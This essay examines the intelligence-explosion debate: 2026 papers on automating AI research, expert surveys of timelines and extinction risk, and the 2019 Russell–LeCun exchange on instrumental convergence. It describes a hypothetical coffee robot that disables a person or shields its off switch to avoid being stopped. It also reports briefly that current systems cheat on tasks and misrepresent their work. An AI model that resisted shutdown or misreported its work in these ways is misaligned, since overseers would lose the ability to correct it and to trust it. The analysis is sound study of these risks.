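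Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Existing studies imply that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point. The researchers also assumed that each 1% of extra research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year. So the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents came out. The product is therefore about 9/15, or 0.6, which is below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

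They call this a rough calculation, and different inputs could easily change the answer. They list one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop sustains itself. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it yields less than they assumed, and the loop is weaker than 0.6.

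The figure of 0.6 is compatible with estimates of r above 1, because it describes a period when people still did much of the research, while r describes what would happen once AI did all of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the gain from each point had been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even then, the acceleration might be brief. If two processes each account for half the cost of training an AI system, and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations growth spurts and think they are likely.

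An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where it can quickly test whether a change worked, without improving as fast at tasks that matter more to the economy. This is the economic version of Chalmers's question about linked abilities. On this analysis, machines designing better machines might not lead to the explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, because returns could diminish or one part of the process could hold up the rest.

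### What the September paper claims

Chan and colleagues released their paper on 28 September 2026. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Unlike the definition that Cunningham and colleagues use, this one does not require infinite capability in a finite time, so Ord's result about infinite growth does not rule out such an explosion.

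The researchers are more confident in some claims than in others. They are most confident that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and they think people should take seriously the possibility that it will do all of it in that time. They call the evidence for an explosion "preliminary and sometimes mixed", and conclude only that automation "might soon trigger one". They give no probability. They therefore hold that a singularity is possible and close enough to prepare for.

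Much of their case depends on the number of workers that AI could add. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used around 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, compared with the few thousand people who now do this work at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million.

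The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts workers rather than how much they would produce. Twenty million researchers would duplicate much of each other's work, and they would all need computers for their experiments.

Computing power may be the most serious obstacle. If larger AI systems need proportionally larger experiments, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't know whether larger systems do need such experiments. Small experiments sometimes predict well what will work at full size, and better methods might extend this. But small experiments may also reveal little about the largest systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and 10% on final training runs.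 Experiments evidently use a lot of computing power, and millions of additional researchers would want to run more of them.

Data could be another obstacle. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can learn from its own attempts because a computer can quickly check the answers, but biology often requires slow experiments in the real world. Chan and colleagues also concede that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate. Present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

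The paper describes three dangers, none of which is a robot revolt. First, new abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Second, people could lose control of AI systems because they no longer understand the research that produces them. The third danger is mostly about what people would do to each other. A company or state with a modest lead could turn it into a decisive one, and rivals might try to prevent this by force.

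### How people received it

Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the paper in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Readers have some reason to be cautious about authors who work at AI companies, since claims that AI is about to transform the world can help sell it. Much of the evidence on automation also comes from those companies. But these authors are asking governments to supervise their own employers, which would not obviously help sales.

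The Romanian site HotNews.ro noted that Yann LeCun, often named with Hinton and Bengio as one of the three "godfathers" of AI, did not take part. The signatories therefore don't speak for the whole field, but his absence is not an argument against them. The most useful criticism comes from Ord and from Cunningham and colleagues, who published before the paper's release. Chan and colleagues cite both and accept many of their findings. They agree, for example, that gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

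The paper ends by warning that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins. Headlines reported this condition less accurately. Olson (2026) changed it in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. AI had already begun to help improve itself by then, and the paper leaves open whether this leads to an explosion. Stan's (2026) headline, *The window for action may close*, omitted the condition.

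Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast it is progressing. They also suggest preparing ways to slow or pause that research, and emergency plans in case that fails. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research institute where Chan works, includes "a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the options. In Chalmers's terms, they are asking governments to have a defeater ready. They acknowledge that such powers are risky, since a government could use them to hold back every company except one it favoured.

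## The IEEE Spectrum chart of 2008: who holds which view

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, published a special report on the singularity, with a two-page chart that colour-coded well-known people by their views. Nick Bostrom objected that his colour was wrong. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers said it was sceptical, and since 2016 pollsters have questioned thousands more. The answers vary widely, and small changes in a question can move the expected date of human-level machines by decades.

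### A creed and its critics

*Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the IEEE Spectrum report, treated the singularity as a religion. He wrote of "the creed of the singularitarians" and repeated the joke that the singularity was "the rapture of the geeks". In his article, the science writer John Horgan likewise called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", according to Andy Ross's abridgement of the report.

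Zorpette mostly attacked the hope of escaping death by copying one's mind into a computer. He noticed that people with this hope tended to predict the technology just soon enough to benefit from it themselves. That is a fair reason to examine closely the dates predicted by someone like Kurzweil, who turned 60 in 2008. But a convenient forecast can still be correct, and the suspicion of wishful thinking doesn't apply to Vinge, who was uneasy about the singularity, or to Joy, who dreaded it.

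Zorpette also thought that the idea of "a conscious machine" was central to every version of the singularity, but Good's argument needs only machines that are skilled at designing machines. Adding consciousness made the subject look more mystical than it was, and closer to a robot revolt. Zorpette believed that the brain is a computer and that recreating consciousness in a machine was "a matter of time", but he thought the believers' timetable was far too short.

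The editors looked mostly for contributors who had not yet taken sides. The contributors included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the economist Robin Hanson and Nordmann, who objected in *Singular Simplicity* to extending past trends.

The report also included short statements by ten prominent people, mostly from the technology industry, and some are hard to classify. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, said that runaway growth in intelligence would never happen, but he expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon. Walsh took much the same view eight years later. The investor Esther Dyson was interested only in a singularity that came from biology. Eric Hahn, a software entrepreneur, didn't say whether he expected one but hoped that the new intelligence wouldn't run Windows.

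### Bostrom's green label

Paul Wallich's chart for IEEE Spectrum, *Who's who in the singularity* (2008), used green for a "true believer, thinks it will happen within 30 years". Bostrom pointed out in an online comment that the chart marked him green even though it correctly quoted him as giving "less than a 50% probability to superintelligence being developed by 2033". He also rejected the "central argument" that the chart attributed to him, that people would one day kick themselves for not having brought the singularity about sooner.

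There is one narrow way to defend the label. Thirty years from 2008 is 2038, five years later than the date in the quotation. Suppose Bostrom put the chance at 49% by 2033, and that superintelligence was equally likely to arrive in each year that it hadn't arrived already. His chance for 2038 would then be

1 − 0.51^(30/25) ≈ 55%

If he had started from 40%, it would be 46%. Neither figure is what people usually mean by a true believer.

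The green label combined how likely someone thought a singularity was, how soon they expected it and how devoted they were to the idea. A person certain of a singularity in 2100 could not be green, although she would be far surer that it was a matter of time than Bostrom, whose answer put him in the "possible" camp. Each person's estimates of the chance of a singularity by 2038 and the chance of one ever happening would have been more informative than a colour.

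In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked several people when computers would be as capable as the brain, and Bostrom was still cautious. He said in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* that human-level AI within a few decades "seems credible", but stressed that it could come much sooner or much later.

### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 people, including Horvitz, Selman, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They talked by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

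Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's conclusion was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some members wanted more research to better define an intelligence explosion, and many thought it worth studying how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

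Panel members have time to discuss what the words mean, unlike people answering a questionnaire. But "overall" could cover two dissenters or ten, and the interim report gives no vote or probabilities. It also puts three claims into one sentence, so a reader can't tell whether the members doubted each equally. People who discuss a question for months also influence each other.

The panel's view was reasonable for 2009, when the chairs admitted that many researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. About five years later, Selman reported in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Horvitz later put his name to the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which warned that automating AI research might soon set off an intelligence explosion. His two judgements could be consistent,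 because the evidence had changed so much in between.

### Asking thousands of researchers

A survey records each person's answer separately. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a series of surveys since 2016. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. For the latest edition it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. AI Impacts asked the questions in December 2024 but published the answers only in September 2026.

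In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the two main questions about timing. One is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, not what companies will adopt. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance for each.

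| Survey year | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last two columns should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks. In 2024 they were 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098, so a journalist could use the survey to support either an alarming headline or a reassuring one. Nobody knows why the gap is so large, but Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons. For example, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

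Another difference in wording had a smaller but still large effect. Half the participants gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

The trend is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions each time. The date by which researchers expect machines to be able to do every task moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022. In the next survey, after the launch of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years closer, which the wording of the questions can't explain. The researchers surveyed may have overreacted to ChatGPT, but the date moved another five years closer in 2024.

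### Is the argument for an explosion correct?

AI Impacts also asks about the intelligence explosion. Participants suppose that machines can already do every task, then read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technology, including AI itself, would improve faster, and that within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. They then estimate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct".

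*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% of participants put the chance above 60%, 21% put it at about even, and 50% put it at 40% or lower. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was about even, which the survey defined as 41–60%.

The same survey answers can sound quite different depending on who presents them. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites the 53% of participants in 2023 who gave an explosion at least an even chance. But Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave it substantial credence. Their reading is better because the "even chance" band starts at 41%, so it includes people who think an explosion is somewhat less likely than not. The question is also conditional. Someone who gives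 a 50% chance to machines doing every task by 2047, and a 50% chance to the argument if they do, gives only a 25% chance to both.

Answers to two further questions suggest that most of these researchers expected rapid but not sudden change. The median participant in 2023 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of machines matching people, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines becoming vastly better than people at every profession, the median chances were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. This is close to Chalmers's third premise, which allowed decades for the step to superintelligence.

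By October 2026, the news site Cybernews had polled 103 researchers, and 26% said that AI able to improve itself with little human help already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Three researchers, just under 3%, said it never would. The sample is small, but it suggests that few people who work on AI now hold that view.

### Questions about disaster

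In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5% the year before. The average was 18% because some people gave very high estimates. Newspapers often report these figures as the chance of extinction, which leaves out the cases where people survive but permanently lose control.

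More of these researchers worried about false information than about a robot revolt. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. People can worry more about a harm they think very likely than about one they put at 10%, even if the second would be much worse. This probably also explains why only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question.

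Other surveys define disaster differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. This result sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts figures partly because the examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

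The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions, then scores them as events unfold. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's summary, a Bloomberg article drawing on the institute's polls concluded that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds remain worryingly high. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

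Even these surveys can be misreported. The institute had said that its panel gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, objected that 28% was the panel's estimate of the chance that this scenario would match reality better than the alternatives. A panelist could find all three descriptions of 2030 rather poor and still say which was the least bad. According to the commenter, the institute agreed to correct the wording.

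METR (2025) worked with the institute on a narrower question. In a pilot, it asked 8 experts and 10 forecasters known for their accuracy what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The group was far too small to represent anyone else. But a conditional question helps locate a disagreement, because people who accept the same premise can disagree only about what follows from it.

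### Who replies

A low response rate leaves wide uncertainty about the views of everyone invited. If one invited researcher in ten replies, and half of those put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It would be near 5% if nearly all the worried researchers replied and most of the others did not.

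AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this happened. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that participants who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risks, so their lower response rate would reduce the overall figures.

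None of this corrects for people who were never on the list. Staff at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts draws on, so the surveys probably include too few of them. Their views reach the public mostly through interviews, which are also prone to selection bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees, whom it had found through its own contacts and acknowledged were not representative.

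The estimates from company staff are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, without a date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

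If the probability is the same each year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% in three years is about 33% a year. Williams's annual figure is therefore over thirty times Hubinger's, although 70% is only seven times 10%. Irving's figure can't be converted to an annual rate.

### Eleven people in their own words

The individual views in the table fit the three positions awkwardly. The 2008 statements, except Bostrom's, come from Ross's abridgement, and the 2017 statements come from IEEE Spectrum. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Hinton and Bengio's words come from the paper they wrote with Chan and colleagues.

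| Person | Year | In their own words | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | 2008 | "I'll stand by that claim, assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes" (he would be surprised by no singularity before 2030) | Matter of time |
| John Casti, complexity researcher | 2008 | "The only real issue for me is the time frame" | Matter of time |
| Nick Bostrom | 2008 | "less than a 50% probability to superintelligence being developed by 2033" | Possible |
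| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | 2008 | "It might happen someday" (but he doubted it would within two centuries) | Possible |
| Jeff Hawkins | 2008 | "there will be no singularity, no runaway growth in intelligence" | Never, but expects superhuman machines |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | 2008 | "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" | Close to never |
| Rodney Brooks | 2017 | "It will be well over 100 years before we see this level" (human intelligence and consciousness) | Possible, and gradual |
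| Gary Marcus | 2017 | "it could still be 20 to 50 years" (reading and reasoning as fluently as people) | Possible |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | 2026 | automating AI research "might soon trigger one" (an intelligence explosion) | Possible |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (a "meaningful risk") | Not stated: he is talking about control |

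Some of these people have since changed their views. Hofstadter said in 2023 that the progress of language models had shaken his beliefs about the mind, so his 2008 statement is a poor guide to his current view. Hinton, who once thought machines smarter than people were decades away, left Google the same year to warn about them, and Bengio also became much more worried. Brooks went the other way. In 2008 he thought a machine with four childlike abilities, including the language of a four-year-old and the dexterity of a six-year-old, might take 10 years or 100 to build. By 2017 he expected human-level machines to take well over a century, though machines have since passed his test for language.

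Others often end up in the wrong group. Yann LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but not that machines will eventually reach it, though people sometimes confuse the two. Marcus made the same distinction in 2017, when he said that current techniques were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense but that later ones would have no such limit. A chart that divided people only into believers and sceptics would group both men with Landgrebe and Smith, who think human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

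### Profession and money

People's professions seem to affect which question they answer. The neuroscientists in Horgan's 2008 article were mostly judging whether anyone could copy a brain or connect one to a computer. Wolf Singer called an imminent singularity science fiction, and Gerald Edelman thought that believers vastly underestimated the brain's complexity. They may well have been right about brains, but the leading AI systems of 2026 weren't made by copying a brain, so the neuroscientists' expertise mattered less than it had seemed to.

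Profession doesn't determine a person's view, though. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, also neuroscientists, were confident that people would eventually build a conscious machine. AI researchers disagree among themselves just as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which may explain some of the disagreement about risk. Grace and colleagues also point out that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it.

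Commercial interest is an even worse guide to who holds which view. In 2008 Gordon Moore of Intel and T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor were both sceptics, though they had made their fortunes in chips and stood to gain if people believed that computing power would transform everything. Moore added that he didn't know why he felt that way.

In 2026 the suspicion fell on employees of AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, insisted in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". But Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

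She has a point, but it is hard to see what a company gains when its staff talk about a 50% chance of extinction. AI Impacts found in 2023 that the median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% among both university and industry researchers, so the concern isn't limited to people with a financial stake in AI companies.

Self-selection may matter more than money. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Safety teams therefore attract people who already think the danger is serious, so the number of worried people on them is weak evidence of how serious it is.

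## Hawking, Musk and the Terminator, 2014 to 2019: how the debate reached the public

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI could destroy humanity, and newspapers illustrated the story with killer robots from the *Terminator* films. A Washington think tank gave the two men a mock prize for holding back progress, and scientists advising the Pentagon dismissed the threat. By 2019 researchers were arguing about whether a machine would stop people from switching it off even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. Surveys and experiments give some idea of what the public feared, but much less of whether the fear came from films.

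### The warnings and the pictures

Musk called AI "more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking warned that it could "spell the end of the human race", according to Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. Musk also spoke of "summoning the demon". Eden quotes a 2014 article in which Hawking and his co-authors wrote of "the worst thing to happen to humanity in history". Eden takes this to apply if people take no precautions, a condition that headlines rarely include.

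Two open letters followed in 2015. The first was about keeping AI under human control, and the second, in July, called for a ban on autonomous weapons, as IBTimes UK reported. The first letter was much calmer than the coverage of it. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015), a blog post, called it "neither alarmist nor reactionary" and noted that it came with a detailed list of research priorities. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, all signed it. LeCun later became the best-known critic of warnings like Musk's, so the two sides had more in common than the press suggested.

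Eden complained that popular articles kept showing Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. According to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, LeCun said in 2017 that the picture used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent", though he was seeing less of it by then. He was surely exaggerating, but others had the same impression. In the essay collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the founders of the AI company DeepMind wrote that doomsday images in the media were no surprise given how Hollywood portrays AI. They thought human-level AI was not around the corner, but wanted people to take its safety very seriously.

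### A mock prize and two reports

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes new technology, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the year's worst anti-technology ideas. Its ten nominees in December 2015 included "alarmists" such as Musk and Hawking and, separately, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" (ITIF, 2015). In January it announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of the public vote (ITIF, 2016).

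ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk. He objected that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten policymakers and the public, which would erode support for AI research. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the award "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good.

Contrary to Atkinson's forecast, investment in AI rose steeply while warnings of extinction became more common. Some later critics complained instead that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. If so, the warnings may have done little to raise or lower funding.

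The 2016 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, was more measured. It found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, a finding compatible with expecting superintelligence in 2060. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) cites the report in pointing out that public concern can lead to regulation with serious repercussions. That is a good reason to find out what the public is concerned about, whether or not the concern is justified.

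JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, wrote a report on AI for the Department of Defense that became public in January 2017. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the group called claims of an existential threat "uninformed" at best. It mentioned Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat" and argued that such fears came from predictions about one small area, artificial general intelligence, while the fastest-moving research was going in other directions.

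This was a fair description of the field in 2017 but a poor guide to where it was heading. The scientists saw deep learning as a way to train a program to give the right output for each input, and thought that its wins at games showed no breakthrough in general machine cognition. Yet the general-purpose systems of the 2020s were built with deep learning. The group did expect AI's successes to keep moving the boundary between existing AI and the hoped-for general kind. It had seen only unclassified research, mostly from universities.

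Motherboard's headline made a stronger claim than the JASON scientists had. They judged the research of the day, and they allowed that general AI would matter to the Pentagon if it advanced significantly. The article also quoted Andrew Owen Martin, a technical analyst who thought building general AI was as misguided as digging a tunnel to the moon. Martin believed it would never be built, whereas the scientists only doubted that it was near.

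### Attacking the plot of a film

Eden had the Luddite Award in mind, among other attacks, when he wrote his 2016 report for policymakers. He charged that critics of the singularity "often attack the plot of films" and believe they have refuted the published arguments. Some had even attributed those plots to authors who had carefully rejected them.

The charge fits ITIF well, because its announcement mentions science fiction and a looming apocalypse but none of Good's or Bostrom's arguments. It fits JASON less well, because those scientists disputed a forecast about the direction of research, which is a legitimate thing to dispute.

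The people giving the warnings were also partly to blame. Eden notes that Hawking and his co-authors used films to explain what they meant by a singularity. Musk's demon has a will and wishes people harm, like the machines in a robot revolt, so a journalist who illustrated his phrase with a picture of the Terminator had not misread it badly.

### Horns, elephants and the wish to dominate

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people expect clever machines to seize power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. Intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, they wrote, and does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Animals evolved their survival instinct through natural selection, which AI systems have not undergone.

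Evidence from other species partly supports Zador and LeCun's argument. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and live largely alone. Female Asian elephants form close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

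This is a convincing case against the robot revolt. It also improves on Samuel's claim that machines have no will, because it explains where animals get their drives and why a machine would not acquire them in the same way. However, it assumes that people will always decide which machines continue. In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin imagined machines that control their own electricity and compete for it. Much as with animals, the machines that lasted would be those whose goals helped them to last. Tracy and Laurin thought that such machines might also learn to cooperate and even come to care about people.

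Zador and LeCun could also be accused of attacking films, since they began with HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator*, and treated both as examples of the same cliché. Skynet becomes aware of itself and starts a nuclear war, whereas HAL turns on the crew to preserve itself. The difference matters because a computer with a mission to complete could have a reason to do what HAL did without any instinct for survival.

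### The coffee robot

Omohundro and Bostrom had already argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running. This is an example of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the argument to LeCun on Facebook after the article came out, and a forum user preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

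Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. However small the chance of an interruption, the robot's best plan is to press the button. Russell stressed that this requires "no built-in survival instinct", hatred or desire for power.

A made-up example shows how this works and how far LeCun's remedy would help. Suppose the coffee is worth one point, there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off, and the designers can deduct 1,000 points if the robot harms anyone.

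| The robot's plan | Chance that the coffee arrives | Average score, coffee only | Average score with the penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee and leave the person alone | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person first | 100% | 1 | −999 |
| Block the off switch without hurting anyone | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the robot gains a hundredth of a point by disabling the person, which is enough to make that the better plan. Zador objected that the model leaves out the risk of a fight. If attacking the person meant a 5% chance that other people would stop the robot, that plan would score only 0.95, and leaving the person alone would be better. He was right, but the risk of a fight protects people only while they are strong enough to fight back. A more powerful robot with the same goal would face less risk and might attack.

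LeCun relied mainly on safeguards of the kind in the last column. He said that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave them out of a very powerful machine, and compared this to building cars without brakes. The penalty makes disabling the person a terrible plan, but it doesn't address the last row of the table. Zador himself had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he wanted to avoid this too, because people would have lost control even though nobody was hurt.

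The designers could add a penalty for blocking the switch, and another for persuading people not to use it. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions to list. He also expected companies to sell AI before it was safe enough.

Two of LeCun's other replies are weaker. He said that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a robot that only fetches coffee, but the discussion had begun with a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a job that never ends. He also said that a second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Even if that were always true, someone would still have to give the second machine the right goal, which was the original problem.

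LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped choosing content to maximize clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, because clever people had given a powerful system the wrong goal. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and changed the goal, as they do with laws and contracts.

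Each man was partly right, since the Facebook example shows that good engineers choose wrong goals and that they can correct them. Wiener had long before asked whether they could do so in time, and the example settles that question only for a system that could not resist correction. Bengio, acting as a kind of moderator, worried that as systems grew more powerful, their mistakes would do more harm and leave people less time to react.

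Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1% meant the death of eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much effort to spend. LeCun also argued for calm on the grounds that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, since engineers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the goal. He compared arguing about the safety of machines that nobody could yet design to arguing about the sex of angels.

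That was a reasonable reply in 2019. It applies less well to the coding agents that companies have since released, which pursue a goal over many steps. Russell didn't accept it even then, because he thought people could see the danger of a fixed goal without knowing how a future machine would pursue it. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they would avoid disturbing things whose value they didn't know.

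Russell clearly won the narrower argument, because the lack of a drive to dominate does not make a machine safe. But his model doesn't show how often a machine would have reason to resist people in practice. Zador compared the murderous plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not an answer most people would think of. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, made a related criticism of both sides. He said they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, or that a machine learns to seek power, but nobody in the exchange offered an estimate.

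### Thirty years of the New York Times

None of the participants defended the Terminator story, and Bengio said that he and LeCun were discussing something quite different. It is harder to find out whether the public made the same distinction. Fast and Horvitz approached the question through newspaper coverage, collecting more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and picking out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any hopes or concerns in it that matched a set list.

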